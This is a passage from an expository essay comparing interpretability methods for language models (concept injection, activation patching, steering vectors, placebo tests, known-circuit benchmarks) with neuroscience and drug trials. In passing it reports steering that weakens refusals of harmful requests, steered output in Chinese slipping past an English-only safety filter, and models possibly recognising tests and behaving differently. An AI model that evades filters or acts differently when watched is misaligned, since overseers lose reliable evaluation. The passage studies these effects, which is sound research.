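| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 |

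The figures depend heavily on the layer, the injection strength and the wording of the question, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Lederman and Mahowald also left out incoherent answers, which strong injections often produce.

The rate at which a model reports injections is meaningful only when compared with its false-alarm rate. Before post-training, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on about 40 per cent of injection trials and 42 per cent of control trials, so it was not detecting the injections.

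Even when a model gives no false alarms, it might name an injected concept correctly without any knowledge of the injection, because steering towards "bread" makes it more likely to output "bread". Lederman and Mahowald suspect that this is how their models got the name right. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75 per cent of the time, whatever the real concept was. It seemed to detect something unusual and then guess. At one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it was also asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 29 per cent of its coherent answers were yes. It reported injections more often than this, so a tendency to answer yes explains some of the reports but not all.

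Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested the steering explanation directly. They injected the same concepts but asked Gemma only for the first word that came to mind. It gave the right word on 3 per cent of trials, compared with 31 per cent when they asked about injected thoughts and counted only exact matches. The injection therefore did not simply make Gemma say the concept whatever it was asked. None of the other five models did clearly better when asked about injected thoughts.

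The wording of the prompt can decide whether a model seems able to detect a change to its activity. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen model during the first part of a conversation, then stopped before asking about it. The model could still use the altered results, because a transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to only 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document on how a model could detect such a change, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. But with a vaguer question about whether any concept seemed especially salient, the model did best after a passage of meaningless filler text.

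Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what models are detecting when they report an injected thought. In the usual test, the injection is the only unusual event, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. They added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When they offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injection.

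*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes a mechanism that fits this criticism, in which ordinary attention heads pick up the disturbance and pass it on, and later layers gradually turn it into an answer, without any circuit dedicated to introspection.

The experiment with altered pictures is a close parallel. Shahbazi and colleagues took the monkeys' confusion between a picture and real stimulation as evidence of what the monkeys had perceived, while Singh and colleagues took the models' confusion between a prompt and an injection as a reason to doubt that the models monitor their own activations. The two readings are compatible, because in both cases the subject's report seems to depend on the unusual state and not on its source. Singh and colleagues add that even a model that could tell a prompt from an injection might be using a simple cue, and that settling whether it monitors its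 own activations requires evidence from its internal mechanism.

A model's answers can also describe an injected concept as part of a picture, much as patients describe stimulation as a change in what they see. Gemma's answers described the injected object as visible in a plain grey picture on 23 per cent of trials. Doubling the injection strength raised this to 51 per cent. When the picture showed a different object, Gemma correctly named the injected thought on only 2.7 per cent of trials. Even when nobody mentioned injected thoughts, up to 87 per cent of ordinary photograph captions included an injected object that wasn't there.

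### Exchanging activations between two runs

Steering adds the same vector whatever the model is doing. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run, so the model itself produced the new value. The researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. For example, John gives a drink to Mary in one sentence, and Mary gives a drink to John in the other. The model should complete the first with "Mary" and the second with "John".

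Suppose the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. The researcher runs the second prompt again but replaces one attention head's output with its output from the first. If the difference is now 0, the share of the effect that this head restores is

(patched − second) / (first − second) = (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5.

Repeating this for every head, layer and token shows where the difference between the prompts can affect the answer. Copying an activation from the first run into the second tests whether it is enough to bring back the answer "Mary". Copying from the second run into the first tests whether the model needs the original activation to keep that answer. If two heads can each produce the answer alone, each will pass the first test but fail the second.

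Neuroscientists have no close equivalent of patching. To copy a brain state exactly, they would have to record the voltage of every relevant cell, the state of its ion channels and the chemicals around it. They would then have to impose all of this on a brain that was already doing something else.

The neuroscience experiments closest to patching play back a small part of a recorded pattern. In 2019, Luis Carrillo-Reid and colleagues trained mice to lick when they saw a certain striped image, and identified groups of neurons in the visual cortex that fired together in response. Activating a few of these neurons with light could make the mice lick as if the image were there. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons can drive the behaviour. But the method is closer to steering than to patching, because the light added spikes to the cells' existing activity and left the rest of the brain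 in the state of a mouse looking at a blank screen.

### When an intervention works in the wrong place

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that when researchers patch a single direction in the activations instead of a whole component, the patch can succeed even if the model stores the information elsewhere.

A simplified version of the problem has three neurons. The first and third copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third. In normal use, information therefore reaches the output only through the third neuron. The first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it only if its value changed.

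| | Activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input is 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input is 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input is 1, after patching one direction | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the researcher patches only the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The two runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding that part changes the output from 1 to 5, just as patching the third neuron would, even though the third neuron hasn't changed. The patch carried the first neuron's difference between the inputs to the output through the second neuron, a pathway that is normally dormant.

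The researcher can find the mistake by patching each neuron separately. Patching the first or the second has no effect, while patching the third changes the output to 5. Makelov and colleagues found the same kind of illusion when GPT-2 Small did the task with Mary and John, and when the much larger GPT-2 XL recalled facts. They also showed a case where patching one direction worked properly, at a place that earlier research on the circuit had identified.

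Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad. Networks often spread information over many units, and a sensible direction may include units that don't affect the output. Some explanations that both sides find reasonable would count as illusions by Makelov and colleagues' test. Wu and colleagues also attributed the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

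The dispute hardly matters to someone who only wants to control the output, since the patch works either way. But a claim about how the model normally produces its answer needs evidence that the patched pathway is active in ordinary runs. The evidence from the monkeys is fairly good in this respect, because the current worked best at sites that normally respond to faces, and at the time when they normally respond. However, the current also made neighbouring neurons fire together in a way that a real face might never cause.

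In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used a form of patching called causal tracing to find where language models store facts. They gave a model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the words "Space Needle" so that it no longer answered "Seattle", and restored one activation at a time from the normal run. Restoring activations in the middle feed-forward layers was especially effective at bringing the answer back. They then changed facts by editing the weights of one of these layers, and the success of the edits seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

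Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested that inference in 2023. They found that edits to a fact did not work best in the layers where tracing had located it, although they should if the fact is stored there. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little, and once the researchers knew which layer they were editing, the tracing result barely helped them predict whether an edit would succeed. In one variant of the task, tracing results were somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

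The tracing may still be right, because it measures which activations carry a fact during a run, while an edit only has to override the answer somewhere along the way. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the mismatch can arise because an edit to one layer can work through a dormant pathway, just as a patch can. In 2025, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch found that well-optimized edits to randomly chosen attention heads could be as effective as retraining the whole model. They concluded that a successful edit is little or no evidence about where a behaviour is located.

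Phillip Guo and colleagues had argued in 2024 that better localization does help with editing, provided that researchers identify the components that look up a fact and not only those that affect the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the researchers asked about the fact in a different format, and when they tried to train the old answer back into the model.

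## Testing interventions as drugs are tested: dose, side effects and placebo

An intervention can be useful even if nobody knows where in the network a behaviour is located. Many drugs helped patients long before anyone knew how they worked. Drug researchers ask how much of a drug a patient needs, what else it does, whether the patient would have improved without it, and how it works. People who steer language models now ask much the same questions about their steering vectors, sometimes in the same terms.

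### How much to give

Drug researchers give different doses and plot the effect against the dose. A common shape for this dose-response curve is

effect = maximum effect × dose / (EC50 + dose),

where EC50 is the dose that produces half the maximum effect. If a painkiller can lower pain by at most 80 points and its EC50 is 10 milligrams, then 10 milligrams lowers pain by 40 points, 30 by 60, and 70 by 70. Each increase adds less than the one before because the drug has already filled most of its receptors. A drug with a low EC50 is potent, and one with a high maximum effect has high efficacy. High doses often do harm, partly because the drug starts to act on other receptors. Doctors therefore look for a therapeutic window, a range of doses high enough to help and low enough to be safe.

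In steering, the counterpart of the dose is the strength, the number that multiplies the vector. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically what happens as the strength α rises. In their simplified model, steering adds αMₖ to the score of each token k. Mₖ measures how much likelier the token is after text that expresses the concept than after comparison text. If pₖ is the token's original probability, the softmax function gives

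new probability = pₖe^(αMₖ) / (p₁e^(αM₁) + p₂e^(αM₂) + …).

The probabilities must add up to 1, so a token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of the tokens the model is currently likely to choose. Steering raises that average, so a token related to the concept can gain probability at first and later lose it to a more strongly related one. The table shows this for steering towards joy, using three invented tokens with M values of 0 for "table", 2 for "happy" and 3 for "ecstatic".

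| Strength | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 44.6% | 1.2% | 45.8% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 80.7% | 6.0% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 64.6% | 35.2% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 19.9% | 80.1% | 100.0% |

The probability of the concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve, while that of "happy" peaks and then declines. The theory also predicts that steering in either direction makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. At small strengths, the damage grows in proportion to α², so doubling the strength quadruples it. At very large strengths, the steering vector dominates the residual stream, and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

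Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models, with 12 concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as predicted, and the damage was smallest at zero strength in every model. To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts at each strength and had another model judge them. Most of the curves of concept frequency against strength were S-shaped. In the exceptions, punctuation marks sometimes became the most likely tokens and the text became incoherent. The theory doesn't cover such cases well, because it treats each concept as a separate set of tokens.

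The researchers suggest finding the largest strength at which the text stays coherent, then choosing the best strength below it. In many early trials of cancer drugs, doctors similarly raise the dose in steps until the side effects become unacceptable.

An intervention's effect on behaviour can also reverse as the dose rises. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, gave a Qwen model 50 tasks and tools for searching the web, running code and asking the user for help. Without steering, the model used no tools in 38 per cent of the tasks. A vector for eagerness to use tools raised this share to 58 per cent at strength 2 but lowered it to 26 per cent at strength 3, where the model made about three times as many tool calls as normal. Anyone who had tested only strength 2 would have concluded that the vector reduces tool use.

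The right dose also depends on what the model is doing. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) estimated the EC50, the dose that produces half the maximum effect, for six models, both in ordinary chat and as agents that used tools over several steps. Gemma-3-12B's EC50 as an agent was 62 per cent of its EC50 in chat, while Llama-3.1-8B's was 21 per cent higher as an agent than in chat.

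Researchers often compare two settings by dividing the effect in one by the effect in the other at a single strength. For one vector in a Qwen model, Pinto found a ratio of about 10 at one strength and 0.84 at another. A single ratio therefore can't show whether a vector's potency or efficacy has changed.

Fitting a whole curve can also mislead. In one model, the fitted curve suggested that the agent needed a much higher dose than the chat model, but the agent's text was already incoherent at the doses that produced this result. Reading the halfway point directly from the data gave a small difference in the opposite direction, and Pinto excluded the case.

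### What else the intervention does

A drug trial records the medical problems that participants develop, whether or not anyone expected the drug to cause them. People who tested steering vectors had usually checked for only a few side effects, such as a loss of truthfulness or reasoning ability. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringControl*, set out to check many more. In a revised version called *SteeringSafety*, they applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered one kind of behaviour at a time and measured the change d in the score on every test of other behaviours. They summarized the side effects as

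entanglement = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n).

If four scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is 0 but the entanglement is about 7, because squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out. An unintended improvement therefore also counts as a side effect.

The 2026 version of *SteeringSafety*, which uses 18 datasets, reports large side effects from steering. Social behaviours, such as not flattering the user, got worse by up to 76 per cent. Steering a model to stop refusing harmful requests lowered its score on commonsense morality by up to 26 per cent. Steering against hallucination (making things up) also changed the political opinions that models agreed with. The shift ranged from 21 per cent to the right to 19 per cent to the left, depending on the model. Reasoning ability hardly changed, so a researcher who tested only reasoning would have missed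 most of the side effects.

Pharmacologists sometimes calculate a drug's therapeutic index by dividing the dose that harms half of patients by the dose that helps half of them. A higher index means a safer drug. Siu and colleagues calculated a similar ratio by dividing the intended effect by the entanglement. For reducing bias in Qwen-2.5-7B, the ratio was 8.70 with one method and −0.05 with another, which slightly worsened the bias. Unlike the therapeutic index, which compares two doses, this ratio compares two effects at one setting, and Pinto's results suggest it might be quite different at another strength.

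An intervention can also get a good overall score while working in the wrong way. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examines steering meant to reduce social stereotypes. The steering suppressed stereotypical answers, as intended, in models that had only learned to predict text, but in models with further training it mostly suppressed unrelated answers.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2026) evaluated steering towards emotions and personality traits in four models. The table gives some of its results for emotions in Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o judged which emotion the model's writing expressed and rated the text from 1 to 5. The questionnaire asked the model to pick its current emotion from a list.

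| Method | Right emotion in writing | Right emotion on questionnaire | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector in two middle layers, strength 3 | 50.3% | 85.7% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Same vector, strength 5 | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vectors in all layers, strength 0.55 | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Same vectors, strength 0.80 | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

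The highest dose produced the right emotion in writing more often than any other method in the table, but the text was barely coherent. The same model usually picked the wrong emotion on the questionnaire, which shows why one measure of success isn't enough. Asking the model for the emotion, with examples, worked better overall but gave less control over intensity.

Only some of the side effects were easy to predict. Anger made the model's language more toxic, but it also made the model less likely to leak private information. Joy made the model easier to talk into answering requests it should refuse, and more biased on several tests. Banayeeanzade and colleagues warn that the automatic graders sometimes misjudged emotional answers, for instance when a model added an excited explanation to a yes-or-no answer. Some of the apparent side effects may therefore be measurement errors.

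Some side effects would not be on any standard list of tests. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 models steered strongly enough toward an emotion began to produce Chinese words that matched it, which an English-only safety filter would miss.

### Placebo and the name of the drug

A patient may improve after taking a drug because the drug worked, because the illness was passing anyway, or because the patient expected to feel better. Drug researchers therefore give some participants a placebo, which looks like the drug but has no active ingredient. They assign people to the two groups at random and usually don't tell patients or doctors who got which. If symptom scores fall by 12 points with the drug and 8 with the placebo, the drug accounts for about 4 of the 12 points.

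A language model reacts to the words that surround an intervention, so a placebo test of steering keeps those words and leaves out the steering vector.

In June 2026, Sid Black and Joseph Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Machinic Psychopharmacology*, which includes such a test. They let two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, steer themselves. Sauers and colleagues had tried something similar with Kimi K2 that April. Black and Bloom's work was mostly a hackathon project. They ran most of the experiments in two or three days, relied heavily on AI-written code and warned readers to expect rough edges.

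The models could choose from 40 vectors. Some had the names of moods or mental states, such as "melancholic" and "focused", and others the names of real or fictional drugs. The researchers made each vector by comparing about 150 short stories, told by a narrator in the corresponding state, with neutral stories. A model could call one tool to take a dose and another to clear all effects. In early runs, models often took so much that they could no longer call the second tool. The researchers then added a monitor, which they called a "trip sitter", to clear the vectors if the model's text broke down.

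In free play, where the models had no other task, both chose "creative", "focused" and "curious" about twice as often as any other vector. A model's first choice can only reflect the vectors' names, because no steering has been applied yet. Later choices may also reflect the steering, and the placebo runs help separate the two influences. The share of unpleasant states among Qwen3-8B's choices was roughly three times as high with real vectors as with placebo, while Qwen3-32B showed no clear difference. The researchers don't know why the smaller model did this, but it may have been testing whether pleasant and unpleasant vectors cancel out.

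The models also frequently acted intoxicated on placebo. Language models learn from many stories about people on drugs, and the placebo runs show that the name of a drug can be enough to produce an imitation. In the real runs, Qwen3-8B took on the persona of a synapse after taking several vectors, including "dissociated" and "lsd", but this alone is not good evidence that the vectors put it into an altered state. To attribute such behavior to the vectors, researchers need to find a difference between the real and placebo runs, as they did for Qwen3-8B's choices.

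In a second experiment, the researchers hid the vector's name by calling it "d1". They applied it during part of a conversation, removed it, and asked the model to identify it from ten options. They had written that part of the conversation themselves, so the model couldn't infer the answer from its own behaviour under steering. They then repeated the question after also clearing traces of the steering from the stored intermediate results for earlier tokens, and the models did about as well as guessing, which would give 10 per cent. Leaving the traces in place raised the average probability of the right answer by 8.2 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 14.3 points for Qwen3-32B.

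Even the larger model therefore assigned only about a quarter of the probability to the right answer. Its result came from a version of the prompt that included an essay arguing that models can introspect, and the essay accounted for about 4.5 of the 14.3 points. The researchers had set each vector's default dose using a small version of the same test, which probably raised the scores. As with injected concepts, a trace of "calm" might make the option "calm" more likely without the model monitoring its own state.

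The researchers next gave the models school-level maths problems. In about 1,000 runs where the vectors were optional, neither model used one. When the instructions required the models to use a vector, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by up to 42 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B's stayed at about 82 to 84 per cent. Because the comparison runs didn't mention vectors at all, some of the loss might have come from the instructions and the extra step, and a placebo group would have shown how much.

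The models did sometimes steer themselves unprompted when a simulated user rejected every answer, right or wrong, for five rounds. With a sarcastic user, Qwen3-8B took a vector in up to 68 per cent of runs. With a neutral or an aggressive user, the rate was only about 10 per cent, so the rate didn't simply rise with hostility. Qwen3-32B's rate stayed below 10 per cent throughout. Qwen3-8B mostly took "focused" and "creative", but its second most frequent choice was "dumbed_down", which it almost never took in free play. The researchers describe this as self-medication, though the models rarely gave a reason for taking a vector. A model might also try an unused tool because everything else has failed.

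Running the same prompt without the vector accounts for the effect of the prompt's words, but not for the disturbance that any vector causes. Drug trials have a similar problem when patients guess from a dry mouth that they are taking the real drug. Researchers sometimes use an active placebo, which causes noticeable side effects but doesn't treat the illness. The closest counterpart in steering is a random vector of the same length. Pinto tested at least five for each case. If random vectors change a behaviour as much as the real one does, the real vector's direction probably isn't responsible.

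### Mechanism of action

A drug's mechanism of action is the chain of causes through which it produces its effect. In The Transmitter, Gershman uses L-DOPA as an example to distinguish this chain from changes that only accompany the effect. The table applies this distinction to an imaginary patient who gets headaches from L-DOPA.

| Treatment | Dopamine | Headache | Parkinson's symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
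| None | Low | No | Severe |
| L-DOPA | Raised | Yes | Milder |
| L-DOPA and a painkiller | Raised | No | Milder |

Dopamine predicts the symptoms in all three rows, but headaches do not predict them in the third. Gershman describes causal mechanisms as the predictive relationships that still hold under such interventions.

Yap's experiments include a case like the headache. Two linear probes, one for a model's tendency to take risks and one for its tendency to use tools, predicted these traits almost equally well from the same activations. But when Yap turned the probes into steering vectors, only the tool-use vector made the model take more actions on its own. The risk vector made it do less. Activity along the risk direction predicted the trait but apparently didn't cause it.

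Some side effects are harder to separate from the benefit. L-DOPA can also cause involuntary movements, and dopamine contributes to both these movements and the improvement, so lowering the dose may reduce both. The same could be true of a joy vector that makes a model less cautious. If the texts used to make the vector mixed joy with eagerness to please, better texts might remove the side effect. But a purer joy vector would not help if later layers use the joy direction itself to compute whether to refuse a request.

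When researchers steer a model, they know exactly which numbers they add, but they know much less about how those numbers change its behaviour. *Why Steering Works*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues, treats steering and several kinds of retraining as versions of one operation, a change to the model's weights in response to a control signal. This general account doesn't explain why steering towards joy in particular makes a model worse at refusing.

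### Can trials replace an explanation?

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors shouldn't insist on explanations from medical AI systems, because medicine often does without them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood. *“Just” accuracy?* summarizes London's view that good empirical support for a system's accuracy matters most, but disagrees with him about decisions on who gets medical resources.

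London also pointed out that plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease implied that doing so would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can kill patients, and London called a general preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this charge.

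The same reasoning could apply to a steering vector or a whole language model. If either performs well in careful trials, people could use it without knowing how it works.

But a trial gives direct evidence only about the conditions it covers. If a system runs 3,000 times without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At a million uses a day, that would be about 1,000 failures. This estimate also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. Pinto's vectors needed different doses in chat and in agent work, so a trial in chat would have given the wrong dose for agents. Unlike a patient's liver, a language model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

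London's position allows for part of this reply, because it would limit each system to the tasks on which trials have shown it to be accurate. That limit is practical for software that reads one kind of scan, but much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, whose users bring it new tasks every day. Knowing the mechanism helps most in untested conditions. For example, doctors know that L-DOPA works through dopamine, so they can predict that a drug that blocks dopamine receptors will weaken its effect, even if nobody has tested the combination.

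In 2025, Blackman reviewed both sides of the medical debate and found the case against unexplained systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not for medical AI in general. This distinction seems sensible, since a doctor who checks each recommendation can catch some of the failures that the trials missed.

### Where vectors and drugs differ

A swallowed drug travels in the blood and acts wherever there are matching receptors. The body converts some L-DOPA into dopamine before it reaches the brain, which can cause nausea, so doctors usually combine it with a second drug that blocks this conversion outside the brain. A researcher who steers a model, by contrast, chooses the layers and tokens at which to add the vector. Conditional steering adds the vector only for certain kinds of prompt, whereas no pill acts only when the patient thinks about a particular subject. Siu and colleagues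 found that conditional steering often reduced side effects without weakening the intended effect, though it worked poorly for bias.

The vector's effects still spread, because the model uses the altered activations in later layers and at later tokens. Its side effects come mostly from how the rest of the model uses the vector's direction, whereas many drug side effects occur because the drug reaches the wrong organ.

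A drug also takes time to leave the body. If half of it disappears every two hours, about 3 per cent is left after ten hours. A researcher can stop adding a vector between one token and the next, but its effects remain in the stored results for earlier tokens and in any text the model wrote under its influence. Those stored results are how the Qwen models could identify a vector after its removal. To withdraw the vector completely, the researcher has to clear them and return to the text as it was before the steering began, which restores the model to exactly its earlier state.

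Patients who take some drugs repeatedly develop tolerance, which means they need a larger dose for the same effect. Their cells may reduce the number or sensitivity of their receptors, or the liver may break the drug down faster. Stopping suddenly can then cause withdrawal symptoms. A model's parameters don't change while people use it, so a steering vector has the same effect on a given prompt each time it is applied at the same dose.

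The closest parallel to drug tolerance so far is the resistance described in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). Weak steering hardly affected the model's answers and strong steering reduced them to nonsense, but at strengths in between the model could sometimes resist the vector. Unlike drug tolerance, this resistance doesn't build up from one conversation to the next. If developers kept training a model while they steered it, its parameters could adjust to offset the vector, and the model might behave strangely once they removed it.

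## Trying the methods on systems where the right answer is known

Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers can check their methods on systems where they already know the answer, much as a company checks a new blood test on people known to have the disease and people known not to have it. A good method should lead them to the right explanation of a system they already understand, and it should find nothing in a system where there is nothing to detect.

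### Neuroscience methods on a video-game chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Other engineers had removed the chip's casing, photographed it under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Those engineers then used this map to build a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment.

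Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would bring them closer to this description.

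They used three games as behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so they studied how each one started up. The table gives some of the results.

| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring analysis | Several "types" of transistor, grouped by their connections | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves | Some transistors' activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn | The five examples shown are not directly related to pixel brightness |
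| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that differed between regions, much like brain waves | The rhythms are a by-product of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences, but also a false link between two parts of the decoder | The two parts work independently |
| Recording all transistors at once | Patterns that followed the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

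Jonas and Kording also removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of the three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the other 385 stopped one or two. If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, a researcher might conclude that it is a Donkey Kong transistor.

A simple example shows why this is wrong. Suppose one transistor helps carry a 1 from the last column to the next when the chip adds two numbers. In binary, one plus one (1 + 1 = 10) needs this carry, but one plus two (1 + 10 = 11) doesn't. If Donkey Kong does the first sum when it starts and Pitfall does only the second, removing the transistor stops Donkey Kong but not Pitfall. But the transistor is part of an adder, and any program that adds two odd numbers needs it.

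### Replies to the microprocessor study

Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* reports that neuroscientists were divided when Jonas presented the work at an MIT workshop. Some told him they'd had the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought the paper put into words what most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

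Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains have far more redundancy than processors, that their connections change as they learn, and that a processor's software is separate from its hardware. Because a game is a list of instructions in memory, the Donkey Kong transistor could not be specific to that game. In a brain, learning changes the connections, so a cell can become specialized for one person's face or one skill. AI models are more like brains in this respect, because training stores what they learn in their weights.

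Sejnowski's point about redundancy is less reassuring. Redundancy is a good reason to expect different results from a brain, but it also makes lesions harder to interpret, as the experiments on self-repair in language models showed. The processor was in many ways easier to study than a brain, because it has no noise and the researchers could record everything and remove exactly one part at a time.

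Better-chosen tasks would probably have helped. Jonas and Kording wrote that the lesions might have been more meaningful if the processor had been doing the same mathematical operation at every step. In the example above, a researcher could have the damaged chip add many pairs of numbers, notice that it failed only when both were odd, and work out that a carry was missing. Jonas and Kording doubted that neuroscientists could do the same, because even a simple task draws on perception, attention and other processes. Isolating one process is easier in a language model, where researchers can use two prompts that differ in a single word.

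### Artificial networks as a testing ground

In 2022, Lindsay proposed testing neuroscience tools on artificial networks and argued that these networks suit the purpose better than a microprocessor does. Their units add up weighted inputs, as many neuroscientists assume neurons do, and they learn their tasks instead of following a designer's plan. Some tools still don't transfer easily, because most artificial networks have no random noise or natural rhythms. Researchers would have to add these before testing methods for studying them.

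Lindsay suggested grading each use of a tool by its outcome:

1. The results are empty or impossible to interpret.
2. They give some intuition but don't suggest a clear next experiment.
3. They suggest a clear experiment.
4. Researchers run that experiment, and it confirms the idea.

Her example is a network that recognizes handwritten digits in pictures with different types of visual noise. A method called demixed PCA tries to split a layer's activity into patterns that vary with the digit and patterns that vary with the noise. If it can't separate them, the method gets the lowest grade. If it can, the researcher predicts that removing the noise patterns will help the network recognize digits, and tests this. The method gets the highest grade only if the prediction is correct.

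Lindsay considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how such a trained network works. Researchers who know the right answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing, and then credit the tool with finding it. They may also build tools that find only the tidy mechanisms people would design. She recommends choosing the tools and networks beforehand and publishing every result, including the failures.

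However, a prediction can be correct even when the explanation behind it is false. For example, patching a normally dormant pathway could change a network's answer and seem to confirm a false explanation.

### Transformers that run a known program

Interpretability researchers can avoid this problem by building a transformer from a program they wrote. They write the program in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer's parts can do, and a compiler called Tracr turns it into weights. For example, a program might calculate, at each position in a text, the share of letters so far that are x. A feed-forward layer marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, and an attention head averages the marks up to that point. For "x a x", the results are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. The correct circuit consists of those two components and the connections they use.

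Compiled weights look very different from those of a normally trained model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes InterpBench, a collection whose developers addressed this by training new transformers to match the compiled ones. The training requires that swapping an activation inside the circuit have the same effect in both models, and it penalizes any contribution from components outside the circuit. The resulting weights look more like those of a normally trained model, and the circuit is still known.

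Few of these models exist. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists 86 programs in InterpBench and 121 in another collection, which GPT-4 wrote. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) prepared a benchmark from both collections for *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, but they had to exclude 48 of InterpBench's models because their circuits duplicated others. They also tried to make transformers from 30 of GPT-4's programs, but one program took too long to compile and 21 of the trained transformers did not reproduce their program's behaviour, which left eight.

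Tan and colleagues tested how well several methods find the connections in a circuit. Each method gives every connection a score, and the benchmark measures how well the scores rank the connections:

AUROC = share of pairs in which the real circuit connection outranks the other one.

Each pair has one connection from the circuit and one from outside it, and ties count as half. Random scores give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

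One method trained a network on 25 models with known circuits and then applied it to 16 unfamiliar ones. Its median AUROC was 0.946, and the middle half of its results ran from 0.841 to 0.980. When the researchers stopped this network from passing information between connections, the median fell only to 0.926. Another method, which needed no known circuits, learned which connections each model had to keep for its output to stay the same. Its median was 0.950, so the two methods did about equally well.

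These scores are good, but they are easy to overestimate. Suppose a model has 100 connections, ten of which belong to the circuit. That gives 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one real and one false connection. If five false connections outrank all ten real ones and the rest of the ranking is perfect, 50 pairs are in the wrong order. The AUROC is then 850/900, or 0.944, even though half of the ten top-ranked connections are false.

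The test models should also have few backup components, because training discouraged every component outside the circuit from contributing. In ordinary models, backup components can take over after an ablation, which makes those models harder to study. A method could therefore do well on this benchmark and still fail on a model that has them. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of this type and suggest testing larger, ordinary ones next. In statistical tests that Claudia Shi and colleagues had run in 2024, circuits that someone had built into a model passed, while circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

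### The dead salmon

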